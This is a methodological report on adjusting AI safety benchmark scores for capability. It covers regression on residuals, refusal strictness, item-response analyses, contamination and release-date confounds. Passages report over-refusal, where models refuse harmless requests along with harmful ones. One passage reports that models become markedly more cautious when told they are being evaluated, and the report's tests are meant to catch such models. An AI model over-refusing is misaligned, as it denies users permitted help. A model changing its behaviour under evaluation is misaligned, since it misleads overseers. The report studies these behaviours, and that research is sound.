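*Adjustment for energy intake in nutritional research* describes a field that residualises the right variable, the predictor. To study the relationship between sugar and blood glucose, researchers regress sugar intake on total energy intake, then use the residual to predict glucose. This is mathematically identical to a multiple regression of glucose on both intakes. Residual safety scores adjust the outcome instead, which is like adjusting the glucose readings for energy intake and leaving sugar intake unadjusted.

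Accounting researchers have made the same mistake as the analyst with the nine residuals. They often estimate how much of a company's reported earnings, investment or spending is abnormal by taking residuals from a regression, then look for what explains those residuals. Chen, Hribar and Melessa show in *Incorrect Inferences When Using Residuals as Dependent Variables* that the usual version of this procedure biases both the coefficients and their standard errors, by amounts that depend on how strongly the predictors correlate. They examined four common research settings and often found significant bias. Their follow-up, *On the Use of Residuals as Dependent Variables*, provides code and sample data that demonstrate the problem.

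The bias can create false positives as well as hide real effects, as Chen and colleagues warn. This can happen with the nine models. Suppose release date has no effect on safety but rises almost exactly in step with capability. If an analyst regressed the residuals on effort and date together, later models would appear less safe, by nearly 4.5 points per step, because date stands in for the capability term that the second regression should have included.

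Ecologists debated this problem earlier. *On the misuse of residuals in ecology* criticizes comparing groups of animals by their residuals from a regression, a practice found in 8% of the papers that the *Journal of Animal Ecology* published in 1999. The standard alternative, analysis of covariance, estimates the group differences and the slope together. The article gives at least four reasons why comparing residuals is incorrect, including that the two methods use different slopes. Freckleton (2002), a separate article with the same main title, extends the criticism to regressing residuals instead of using multiple regression.

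Comparing developers on residual safety scores uses the same procedure, with models in place of animals. In the invented data, developer explains only 10% of the variation in the residuals. But a regression on both developer and capability fits all nine scores perfectly, so developer accounts for everything that capability leaves unexplained.

Wang and colleagues make this kind of comparison when they adjust safety ranks for capability and then measure how much developers differ. Among the seven developers with at least three models, developer accounts for 51% of the variation in adjusted misalignment safety and 67% in adjusted jailbreak safety. The two-step error probably doesn't distort these figures badly, because correlations within developers are on average close to those across all models. Small groups are a bigger concern, because developer averages based on a few models each will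 differ by chance. Correcting for the number of groups lowers the figures to 34% and 57%. The correlation of +0.72 that Wang and colleagues report between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test avoids the two-step error, because they adjusted both measures for capability before comparing them.

Only a tenth of the variation in effort across the nine models is independent of capability, so with noisy scores even the correct regression would give a standard error on effort about 3.2 times as large as if effort and capability were unrelated. An analyst who residualises by hand must also allow for the coefficients estimated in the first step, or the standard errors will be too small. With nine models, two coefficients in the first step and no intercept in the second, the correction is to multiply the estimated variance by 8/6.

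Good standard errors don't make the result a causal effect. *Linear Model and Extensions* cautions against taking "holding other things constant" too literally, because the theorem is pure algebra and nobody has held anything constant. Adjusting for effort also requires a measure of it. Developer fixed effects can replace that measure when all of a developer's models receive the same effort, as they do here, but noise in the capability score would still bias the slope.

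### Who gains and who loses

An omitted factor makes the fitted slope too high if it raises safety scores and is more common among capable models, or if it lowers safety scores and is less common among them. The slope is too low if the factor raises scores but is less common among capable models, or lowers scores but is more common among them.

Which developers benefit also depends on whether they should get credit for the omitted factor. They should get credit for safety tuning, so the error is the part of its benefit that the fitted line assigns to capability. When the slope is too high, developers of highly capable models lose credit and developers of weak ones gain it. If A had done the most tuning and C none, the slope would have been −6.5 and the error would have favoured C, reducing its true deficit of 30 points to 3.

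Developers should get no credit for contamination, so in this case the error is whatever part of its effect remains in the residual. A developer's residual score improves if its models have seen more of the test than is usual at their capability, even if contamination is unrelated to capability and does not bias the slope. An analyst can therefore estimate the effect of capability correctly and still rank the developers wrongly.

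The table applies these rules to the four omitted factors. The signs in the second column are illustrative assumptions and need checking for each benchmark and set of models.

| Omitted factor | Assumed pattern | Fitted slope | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-tuning effort | Raises safety; greater for capable models | Too high | Developers of less capable models | Developers of more capable models |
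| Strict refusal policy, if it counts as safety work | Raises safety; less common among capable models | Too low | Developers of more capable models | Developers of less capable models |
| Release date | Later models score higher and are more capable | Too high | Models that are new for their capability, such as recent small ones | Models that were advanced for their time |
| Contamination | Raises safety; unrelated to capability | Correct | Models that have seen more of the test | Models that have seen less of it |

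The same omission can make a developer look worse on one benchmark and better on another. Suppose that C's extra tuning makes its models refuse more requests of every kind. On a benchmark of harmful requests, much of the improvement appears in the fitted line as an effect of capability, so C's residual scores understate the benefit of its tuning. The same happens to the drop in scores on a benchmark that penalises refusals of harmless requests, so C's residual scores there understate the harm.

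## Checking for developer policy and safety-tuning effort

Two developers' models can score differently on a benchmark of harmful requests because one developer put more effort into safety tuning or has a stricter refusal policy. Either can raise the score, so results on harmful requests alone can't explain the gap, but results on harmless requests often help.

### Strictness and discrimination

Consider three invented models, tested on the same harmful and harmless requests:

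| Model | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 30% | 1.8 |
| Q | 70% | 10% | 1.8 |
| R | 90% | 10% | 2.6 |

P and R both score 20 points higher than Q on harmful requests. P does so by refusing more requests of every kind, while R refuses no more harmless requests than Q.

The last column comes from signal detection theory, which treats each model as if it placed every request on a scale of apparent harmfulness and refused whatever fell above a threshold. If harmful and harmless requests each follow a normal curve on this scale, with the same spread, then

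discrimination = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve, so 90% becomes 1.28 and 30% becomes −0.52. P and Q separate harmful from harmless requests equally well, but P has a lower threshold.

Discrimination doesn't measure effort, because a more capable model may understand requests better after the same safety training, and a developer may spend a great deal on enforcing a strict policy. The two refusal rates can show that a gap is mostly due to strictness, as between P and Q, but not how much training either developer did.

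### How much of a refusal score is strictness

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* gives the best available evidence on how often real models differ in the way P and Q do. The study covers eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items and up to 192 chat models. For each benchmark, it fits the two-parameter logistic model:

probability of passing an item = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The model's ability is θ and the item's difficulty is b. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of passing the item. The item's discrimination, a, sets how quickly that chance rises with ability. Discrimination here is a property of a test item, unlike the discrimination in the table above. A model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty passes 73% of the time if a is 1, and 95% of the time if a is 3. Within each benchmark, the fitted values of a differ by a factor of roughly ten.

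"Ability" is a technical term here. A model passes a HarmBench item by refusing a harmful request, so a high HarmBench ability means that the model refuses readily.

Fitting each benchmark separately gives every model eight abilities. The study then applies factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could reproduce the correlations among the eight, to the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explains 47% of the variance in abilities, two explain 69% and three explain 77%. The three factors are:

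- refusal strictness, with HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark at one end and OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, at the other
- truthfulness, with TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer
- contextual harm, with AdvBench and the health benchmark Health-ORSC

Do-Not-Answer is labeled as a test of refusing harmful requests but falls under the same factor as TruthfulQA, so a benchmark's label is not a reliable way to tell which factor it belongs to.

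Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89 with each other and at −0.67 to −0.77 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, where a model passes by answering harmless requests. Models that refuse more harmful requests therefore tend to refuse more harmless ones, as Desai and colleagues also found. Over-refusal shares 45% to 59% of the variance in ability on the first two benchmarks (the squares of the negative correlations). Much of a safety score of this kind seems to reflect how readily the model refuses.

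It is less certain that the strictness is a choice. A weak model may refuse both kinds of request because it can't tell them apart. The factor analysis also pools all developers and does not estimate each one's strictness separately. Alibaba supplied 36 of the 192 models, while Anthropic supplied six, three of which lacked results on at least one benchmark. The correlations are based on this mix of models and could change with a different mix.

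The strictness factor is better supported than the finding that there are three factors in total. In the study's models fitted directly to the individual items, two dimensions do better than three on one standard criterion. But even a one-dimensional model has strong positive weights for HarmBench (0.92) and SORRY-Bench (0.90) and a negative weight for OR-Bench-Hard (−0.64).

Another experiment in the study suggests that a model's refusal score can be raised with little effort. To test methods for catching models that behave differently under evaluation, the researchers added an instruction to the system prompt, the text that a model receives before the user's message. The instruction told the model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Across 31 runs in which the instruction applied to every item, the median change in HarmBench ability was +1.69, without any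 retraining. On an item with a discrimination of 1, a rise of that size would take a model from passing half the time to passing 84% of the time. A developer that shipped its model with such a prompt would gain on HarmBench, and the model's residual safety score would look like the result of better safety training.

Combining benchmarks can hide or magnify strictness. Refusing more requests raises a model's scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench but lowers its score on OR-Bench-Hard, so these effects partly cancel out in a plain average of the three. Their average pairwise correlation is −0.18. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores raises this to +0.78 and makes the average much easier to reproduce from a small number of items. But the average then measures strictness, and the developers whose models refuse harmless requests most often would score best on residuals based on it.

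An analyst could instead add the over-refusal score to the regression as a control. This changes the estimand, because the regression now compares models that refuse the same number of harmless requests. Q and R would still differ by 20 points, but much of P's lead over Q would disappear. Adding this control is reasonable only if strictness doesn't count as safety work. Reporting refusals of harmful and harmless requests side by side lets readers with either view use the results.

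### Testing whether developers refuse different things

Policies also differ in content. One developer may be strict about cyberattacks and relaxed about song lyrics, while another may do the reverse. Psychometricians developed a method for detecting this kind of difference in exam questions. A question shows differential item functioning if two groups of students pass it at different rates even after the analyst has matched them on ability.

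Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, applied the test to HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard of 81 models. Four of its datasets plausibly measure whether models refuse harmful requests. On three of these, almost every model passes almost every item, with average pass rates of 0.92 to 0.94. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 0.67, separates the models well enough to analyse.

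For each HarmBench item, Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, using the Mantel-Haenszel method:

1. Estimate each model's refusal ability with an item response model.
2. Sort the models into three bands by ability.
3. Within each band, compare how often the two companies' models pass the item, then pool the three comparisons into one statistic.
4. Simulate 5,000 sets of answers in which the developer makes no difference, and record the largest statistic in each set.
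5. Flag an item only if its statistic exceeds 95% of those simulated maxima.

The last two steps keep the chance of even one false flag near 5%, if the simulation is realistic. Stewart and colleagues also ran a logistic regression that uses each model's exact ability instead of grouping models into ability bands. They repeated both checks after estimating separate abilities for HarmBench's three types of item. Standard items are direct requests, contextual items place the request in a longer scenario, and copyright items ask for protected text.

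| Ability used for matching | Items | Flags, Mantel-Haenszel | Flags, logistic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score for all items | 398 | 13 | 17 |
| Standard items only | 199 | 0 | 2 |
| Contextual items only | 99 | 1 | 0 |
| Copyright items only | 100 | 0 | 0 |

An invented example shows how 13 flags can fall to 1. A benchmark has 200 standard items and 100 copyright items. Model V passes 90% of the standard items and 30% of the copyright items, while model W passes 70% of each. Both pass 210 items in total, so they look equally able on a single score. Given that score, V does better than expected on standard items, and W does better than expected on copyright items. If models from V's developer all resemble V and models from W's developer all resemble W, many items will show a developer difference. Matching separately on copyright items compares V with other models that pass about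 30% of them, and the flags disappear.

Whether the flags should disappear depends on why V does so badly on copyright. Stewart and colleagues think that reproducing protected text depends mostly on what a model memorised in training, not on whether it judges the request harmful. If so, copyright items measure something other than refusal, and separate matching corrects a flaw in the single score. But V's developer may have decided to allow long quotations, in which case separate matching treats a policy as a difference in ability and hides it. Stewart and colleagues warn that the finer ability estimates can absorb real differences between developers because they come from the same items under test. The drop from 13 flags to 1 is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic have the same refusal policy.

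The 13 flags are not strong evidence of different policies either. The 11 Anthropic models average fewer than four per band. Models from one company also share training methods, so clustering may have inflated the number of flags. The most suggestive result comes from matching within HarmBench's seven subject areas. Cybercrime still had two flags under Mantel-Haenszel and four under the logistic check, while the other six areas had none under Mantel-Haenszel. Someone looking for a policy difference between the two companies could start by reading the flagged cybercrime items.

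There is also evidence for separate abilities that doesn't depend on the flags. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them from the rest. The best model with a single ability had an average log-loss of 0.322 (lower is better), while the model with three abilities had 0.258. When they removed the copyright items, two abilities predicted only slightly better than one (0.278 against 0.293). Using a single HarmBench ability, as in the item response study, is therefore a tolerable simplification for the standard and contextual items, but a poor one when copyright items are included.

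Stewart and colleagues also compared closed models, which are available only through the developer's service, with open models, whose weights anyone can download. The closed models averaged 0.776 on HarmBench and the open ones 0.507. Despite this large gap, no item was flagged under any of the matching schemes.

The two results are compatible because matching on ability removes the overall gap before the test begins. If developers of closed models did twice as much safety tuning, and this made their models more likely to refuse on every item, the tuning would raise the models' estimated ability. Differential item functioning can show that different developers' models refuse different things, but not that one developer did more safety tuning or chose a stricter policy overall, and those differences are usually more important for the credit question.

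### Developer marks in the capability score

So far this report has treated the capability score as a neutral measure, but developers influence it too. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 capability benchmarks. That is high, but two models with the same overall score can still have quite different strengths.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a pattern in those strengths. It applies principal component analysis to benchmarks created since 2023, using models with at least eight results and filling in missing data from similar cases. The first component captures about half the variance and gives positive weights to a broad range of benchmarks, as a general capability score should. The second component, which is uncorrelated with the first by construction, gives positive weights to tests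 of autonomous work, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative weights to the video test VideoMME (−0.35) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26).

The five models that score highest on the second component are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI, even though the calculation did not use the developers' names. According to the post, this pattern fits Anthropic's known priorities and so is probably deliberate.

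The component is weak evidence because it is only borderline larger than the second component of random data, and a colleague of the post's author suggested the Claude label after seeing the results. Epoch AI's later *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) is more convincing because it doesn't rely on the component. It computes separate capability scores for the two subjects and compares them with each Claude model's general score. Claude's advantage in software engineering holds across most generations. Its deficit in mathematics may be shrinking, since the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are both within one point of their general scores. A developer's effect on its models can therefore change from one release to the next.

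The choice of capability benchmarks can leave such a mark on a residual safety score. Suppose a capability score based mostly on mathematics tests understates a Claude model's general capability by one unit. If the fitted line rises by 2.5 safety points per unit, it predicts 2.5 points too little for that model, so the residual is 2.5 points too high. On a benchmark where safety falls as capability rises, the same mistake would make the residual too low. Neither error comes from how Anthropic trains its models to be safe.

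This problem especially affects AgentHarm, because its scores don't distinguish failure from refusal. If a developer's models are unusually good with software tools for their general capability, they should complete more of the harmful tasks that they don't refuse. Their residuals would then be lower than those of models that refuse as often but use tools less well. An analyst can reduce the problem by including tool-use tests in the capability score or by counting refusals separately from failed attempts.

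Epoch's post also takes the second component as slight evidence that developers must work on each ability separately, instead of raising one general ability that improves everything. If this is true, the capability score partly reflects what each developer chose to train for. Two developers with equally strong pretraining could get different scores because only one of them trained for the abilities in the benchmark set.

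### Proxies for safety-tuning effort

The obvious proxies for safety-tuning effort are what companies disclose, how outside experts grade them, and whether they release their models' weights.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. Several indicators cover exactly the information that an analyst would want:

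- which safety measures the developer applied in post-training
- how well those measures work
- how the developer divides computing power among its teams
- which behaviours it permits, restricts and prohibits in its models

The answers to these questions would come close to measuring effort and policy, but the index gives a point for publishing any answer. A company that disclosed a tiny safety budget would outscore one that kept a large budget secret.

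Companies also disclose least about the resources that go into their models. The average overall score was about 41 out of 100. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most 3 points, and Mistral scored none, on the 34 indicators about data, computing power and other inputs, including how companies divide that computing power.

Transparency scores depend heavily on the work that companies put into disclosure. When Wan and colleagues showed companies their initial scores and invited corrections, the average rose by nearly 10 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19. Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Meta's score fell by 29 points between 2024 and 2025, but 55 of the 100 indicators were new. Reading the companies' technical documents directly would leave gaps. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google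 was late with its documents for Gemini 2.5.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) looks closer to a measure of effort. Seven experts graded nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, and Mistral came last with 0.33. But using the overall grade as a control when comparing safety scores would be partly circular, because the Current Harms area includes results from HELM Safety, TrustLLM and other safety benchmarks.

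Dropping Current Harms and averaging the other five areas removes the direct overlap. Some indirect overlap may remain, since an expert who has seen a company's benchmark results could grade it more harshly or kindly in other areas. The remaining areas are mostly about governance, such as whistleblower protection, published safety frameworks and support for regulation. A company can do well on these without training its models more carefully, and the reverse is also possible. Alibaba has a lower overall score than Meta (0.87 against 1.32) but a better grade for Current Harms (C− against D−).

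The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its evidence makes it hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice, and calls companies' stated commitments an unreliable proxy for what they do. Its three highest grades also go to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable models. If grades used as a control rise with capability, data from only nine companies leave little independent variation to estimate the effect of either.

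Adjusting for a mediocre proxy for safety-tuning effort can leave almost all of the bias in place. In the earlier example of nine invented models, where A, B and C did 0, 1 and 2 units of safety tuning, leaving out effort turned a true slope of −2 into +2.5. Now suppose an index swaps B and C, scoring A at 0, B at 2 and C at 1. The index still has a correlation of 0.5 with true effort, but adding it to the regression moves the slope only from +2.5 to about +2.4, which removes about 3% of the bias. The estimated benefit of one unit of effort is about 1 point instead of 15. An analyst who saw how little the slope moved might wrongly conclude that safety tuning was unimportant, when the index was a poor measure of it.

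Company grades also can't explain differences between models from the same company. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B have AgentHarm residuals of opposite sign, but they share Meta's grade. The transparency index has a similar limit because it assesses one flagship model per company.

Anyone can check whether a model's weights are open, and this can vary within a company. It also appears to predict HarmBench scores well, given the gap of 0.269 between closed and open models in HELM Safety. But the gap mixes several causes. A closed service may screen requests with filters that are not part of the model, and a developer of open models may expect whoever deploys them to add safeguards. The two groups may also differ in capability. Developers of open models also differ in how much they disclose. Wan and colleagues found an average transparency score of 81 for IBM and AI21 Labs, and 30 for DeepSeek,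 Meta and Alibaba. Treating "open" as "little safety tuning" would give all five developers the same value.

For developers that release both a pretrained model and its finished version, the change in safety score between the two is a better starting point. It is specific to one model and does not depend on how much the developer publishes about its methods. It still measures the effect of post-training rather than the effort put into it, and it includes the effects of refusal policy and ordinary instruction training. To separate these effects, researchers need to change the safety data while keeping the rest of the training the same.

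## Checking for release date, training-data vintage and contamination

A model's release date is usually public, unlike its safety-tuning effort, so it is the easiest omitted factor to add to a regression. Its estimated effect is hard to interpret, however, because many other things change with release date.

| What may change with release date | Why it could affect a safety score | Comparison that helps to isolate it |
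|---|---|---|
| Training-data vintage | Newer text probably covers AI safety more | Pretrained models from one developer, with data from different periods |
| Safety methods and tuning effort | Developers of later models can use newer research | The change in score between a pretrained model and its finished version |
| Training on the test task | Developers know what kinds of question the public tests ask | The same items in a different format |
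| Contamination | Test items have had longer to spread into training data | Original and reworded items, or items published before and after data collection |
| Recognition of tests | A model may act more cautiously when a prompt looks like a test | The same requests with and without signs of a test |

Adding release date to the regression removes the average effect of all five. That is acceptable for the credit question, which compares a developer's safety work with what was typical that year. It would be a mistake when asking whether the industry's models are getting safer, because the date term would absorb the improvement.

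### A date trend read as safety work

It is easy to turn a trend in safety scores by release date into a claim about safety work, as Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues (2024) do in *LLMs Lost in Translation*. They built M-ALERT by translating ALERT, a benchmark of about 15,000 English prompts designed to draw out unsafe answers, into German, French, Italian and Spanish. They tested about 40 models and used another model, Meta's Llama Guard 3, to label each answer safe or unsafe. Newer models tended to score higher, which the researchers took to suggest "ongoing safety efforts".

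The paper's limitations section gives a rival explanation. ALERT had been public for more than six months, and large developers openly said they used it, so some models' training data may have included it. The trend also uses raw scores, so it includes any gains that came from the newer models being more capable.

Published scores for Meta's Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are the same size and came out three months apart, allow a rough check. From the older to the newer, the average safety score rose from 96.7% to 98.7% for the finished models but fell from 70.8% to 69.5% for the pretrained ones. The improvement therefore came from post-training, and newer pretraining data is unlikely to explain it.

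The other check uses the translations. A model that had memorised ALERT's English prompts should do best in English, but Llama-3.1-8B scores 97.2% in English and between 98.8% and 99.4% in the other four languages. Most of this gap comes from one category, requests for propaganda. Mistral-Small also does worst in English. These results are evidence against memorised prompts for these two models, but not against safety training on similar requests, which could carry over from one language to another.

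Some of the release dates are doubtful too. The paper gives nearly all its Qwen2.5 models the same date as most of its Gemma 2 models, 28 June 2024, which looks like a copying error. Qwen2.5 models make up about a third of the sample, so anyone reusing the trend should check the dates first.

### Separating date from training on the test task

Experiments can sometimes separate the causes of a date effect. The best example is *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025). Training on the test task means using knowledge of a benchmark's task during training, without using the test items. The paper treats this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and gives several examples from late 2023 onwards. The developers of Qwen and OLMo 1.7 included instruction data in pretraining. Stability AI rewrote some of StableLM 2's pretraining data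 to resemble question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by checking how candidate mixtures affected benchmark results.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 pretrained models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They estimated each model's pretraining compute as six times its number of parameters times its number of training tokens, and then fitted this regression:

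accuracy = chance accuracy + α × max(0, log compute − threshold) + θ × newer

The max term keeps a model at chance accuracy until its compute passes a threshold, after which accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. "Newer" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest, so θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal compute. The standard errors are clustered by model family.

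The newer models scored 7.3 points higher on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K. Taken at face value, these gaps mean that developers had learned to train much better models with the same compute.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each benchmark, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved a lot and newer ones only a little, and both gaps shrank to half a point.

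This result alone doesn't show that task training caused the original gaps, so the researchers ran a controlled version using only the older models. They left one copy of each model unchanged and trained another copy on the task data for a single pass. They gave this training only to models with at least as much compute as the smallest newer model. This created gaps much like those between the old and new models. Further task training for both groups then removed the gaps.

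| Gap at equal compute, in points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models minus older models | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after equal practice for all | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice minus older models without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after further practice for both groups | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Contamination could still explain part of newer models' original advantage on MMLU, if its questions had leaked into their training data. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, help to rule this out. Their usual format doesn't show the model a list of options, and instead scores the answer that the model rates most probable as a continuation of the question. In this format, newer and older models differed by about a point or less. When the researchers rewrote the same items as MMLU-style multiple-choice questions, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Memorised answers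 should have helped in both formats, so the lead more likely came from skill at multiple choice. Consistent with this, removing the list of options from MMLU cut the gap there from 7 points to less than one.

After training on MMLU-style questions, the gaps on ARC and HellaSwag also fell to about one point. Training data can narrow the gaps if it resembles the test's task, even if it covers different subject matter.

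The evidence is weaker for GSM8K. Even if newer models had learned real mathematical skills from better pretraining data, 600,000 practice problems might have taught older models the same skills and closed the gap. The format experiment covers only multiple-choice tests, so it can't rule this out. An adjusted score is best read as what a model can do after specialist training, which may differ from what its users get.

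Before practice, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2 models and EleutherAI's Pythia models, which performed no better than chance. Afterwards, all three families followed almost the same line. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report similar results for 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, the kind that most safety comparisons use.

Equal practice also makes capability scores track compute more closely. Among the older models, a linear fit on log compute explained 63% of the variation in MMLU accuracy before any practice and 95% after practice on 64,000 examples. Equal practice would therefore worsen the problem Kearns describes, that capability scores act as a proxy for model size.

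### Why equal practice means something else for safety

All of these experiments used capability benchmarks. An analyst could apply the same method to a refusal benchmark by fine-tuning every model on the same harmful requests and approved answers before testing. That would suit the scaling question because it would hold part of the safety training constant across models.

Training a model to refuse requests like those in HarmBench is training on the test task, but it is also a large part of ordinary safety tuning. Giving every model the same practice on the task would erase the benefit of the developers' own work along with any unfair advantage, so we could no longer use the comparison to judge how much credit the developers deserve.

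Changing the format of the requests is a better way to check whether a developer deserves credit for its models' safety. If one developer's models refuse more harmful requests in a benchmark's usual wording, the analyst can put the same requests into longer conversations, other languages or tasks with software tools. If the advantage persists, it is more likely to reflect safety in general. If it disappears, the developer has probably trained for a narrow style of prompt. A new format that is much harder to understand will also test capability.

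Giving models equal practice requires access to their weights and a fair amount of computing power. Fine-tuning the 56 models, including the variations, took about 10,000 hours on H100 chips. For closed models, usually only reformatting is possible, and it is limited because scoring answers without listing them requires probabilities that many services do not provide.

### How contamination changes a residual

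Contamination can affect either axis of the regression. Suppose that leaked items raise a model's safety score by some amount and its capability score by another. The higher capability score also raises the safety score that the fitted line predicts, so:

change in residual = safety inflation − slope × capability inflation

The fitted slope for the nine invented models was 2.5, so each inflated capability point costs a model 2.5 points of residual safety. Model B5 had a capability score of 5, a safety score of 55 and a residual of zero. If a leaked test raises its capability score to 6, the line predicts 57.5 and the residual becomes −2.5. B5 now looks less safe than expected although its behaviour hasn't changed. (Fitting the line again with the inflated score gives −2.2, because B5 pulls the line slightly towards itself.)

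| What leaked | Safety inflation | Capability inflation | Change in residual, slope +2.5 | Change in residual, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety test only | 5 | 0 | +5 | +5 |
| Capability test only | 0 | 1 | −2.5 | +2 |
| Both | 5 | 2 | 0 | +9 |

The effect of leaked tests depends on the sign of the slope. On a benchmark where more capable models do worse, such as WMDP, a leaked capability test makes a model look safer than it is. Where the slope is positive, a developer whose training data contains every public test might show no change, because the inflation in its capability scores cancels the inflation in its safety scores.

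Leaks affect a comparison only if they inflate some models' scores more than others'. If every model gains the same amount, the fitted line shifts with the scores and the residuals stay the same. For a given slope, the gap between two models' residuals changes by the difference in their safety inflation minus the slope times the difference in their capability inflation.

The same rule covers training on the test task when it raises a capability score without raising the ability the analyst wants to measure. Suppose two models have equal pretraining compute and behave equally safely, but one is from before November 2023 and the other from after. Suppose also that the fitted safety score rises by half a point per point of capability. If the capability measure is MMLU and the newer model has the average advantage of 7.3 points, its residual will be about 3.7 points lower than the older model's.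 With GSM8K, the difference is about 9.6 points. A "newer" term in the safety regression would absorb the average shift, along with any real change in the safety of newer models.

Combining many benchmarks limits the effect of a leak in any one of them. With equal weights on the twelve benchmarks that Ren and colleagues used, a leak that raised one result by one standard deviation would raise the capability score by about a tenth of its own standard deviation. Combining benchmarks helps less against task training, which can affect many of them at once. If half of the twelve were multiple-choice tests and all of those rose by one standard deviation, the capability score would rise by about 0.6 standard deviations.

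### How large contamination effects can be

The rule needs estimates of how much contamination inflates scores. Controlled experiments can supply them because the researchers know exactly what leaked. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained small language models from scratch, mixing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set into the training text. MATH contains 5,000 competition problems, and a model must write out its answer to each.

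With up to 10 copies, accuracy stayed close to that of a clean model. It rose sharply at around 100 copies, where models came close to a perfect score when they always chose the most probable next word. A yes-or-no record of whether a test leaked is therefore a poor control variable, because leakage could account for almost none of the score or almost all of it.

The gains came from memorisation. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, accuracy fell to roughly zero, the same as the clean models. The difference between a model's scores on original and reworded problems can therefore be used to estimate how much memorisation inflated the original score, provided the two versions are equally difficult.

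Test settings and later training also changed the size of the effect. Sampling words more randomly, at a temperature of 1, cut the accuracy of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for lightly contaminated ones. Training for longer on fresh text weakened the advantage from contamination. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems made models that had trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test set better at predicting its solutions, but made models that had trained on more than 10 copies worse. Two developers could therefore let the same test into their training data and have their scores inflated by very different amounts.

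These figures are hard to apply to commercial models. The largest model in the experiment had 344 million parameters and trained on about 7 billion tokens, so 100 copies of MATH made up about 2% of its training text. In the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3 8B, 100 copies would be about 0.001%. But larger models in the experiment benefited more from the same number of copies. The experiment shows convincingly that contamination can produce a worthless score, but it doesn't show how much a particular commercial model has gained.

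Safety benchmarks may also leak differently from mathematics benchmarks. A mathematics problem on the web often comes with its solution, while a list of harmful requests can be published without any refusals. Training on the requests alone gives a model no obvious reason to refuse them. Leaks seem to be a bigger problem for tests with fixed answers, such as TruthfulQA, and for requests that circulate together with other models' refusals. Refusals are also short, and in the MATH experiment shorter memorised answers were more robust.

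### Why exposure time can't be separated from date

Without rewritten items, an analyst might try to estimate contamination from time alone. Exposure time is how long a benchmark had been public when a model's training data ended:

exposure = model's data date − benchmark's publication date

Suppose that each year of exposure adds λ points to a score. An analyst with many models and many benchmarks might give every model its own intercept, for its general strength, and every benchmark its own intercept, for its difficulty:

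score = model intercept + benchmark intercept + λ × exposure

Substituting the definition of exposure and rearranging gives:

score = (model intercept + λ × model's data date) + (benchmark intercept − λ × benchmark's publication date)

The first bracket is the same for all of a model's results, and the second is the same for all results on a benchmark. The model and benchmark intercepts can therefore absorb any value of λ, so the regression fits equally well whether leaks add nothing or 10 points a year.

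For example, suppose two models have training data up to 2024 and 2026, and two benchmarks were published in 2021 and 2023. The newer model has two more years of exposure to both benchmarks. If each year of exposure adds 3 points, the newer model scores 6 points higher on each, exactly as it would if exposure had no effect and the model were 6 points better. Adding more models or benchmarks wouldn't separate these explanations. The problem is easier to see with only one safety benchmark, because its publication date is fixed and each additional year of training data adds a year of exposure.

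A contrast between before and after publication escapes the problem, because whether a benchmark came out before a model's data ended depends on the two dates together. Here are some invented scores:

| Model's data ends | Benchmark published in 2023 | Benchmark published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 70 (could have leaked) | 60 (could not have leaked) |
| 2026 | 80 (could have leaked) | 75 (could have leaked) |

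The newer model scores 10 points higher than the older model on the older benchmark, which could have leaked into both models' training data. It scores 15 points higher on the 2025 benchmark, which could have leaked only into its own. The extra 5 points are an estimate of the effect of publication. This estimate assumes that without leaks the newer model would have gained equally on both benchmarks, and it would be wrong if, say, the 2025 benchmark tested a skill that developers had only recently begun to train.

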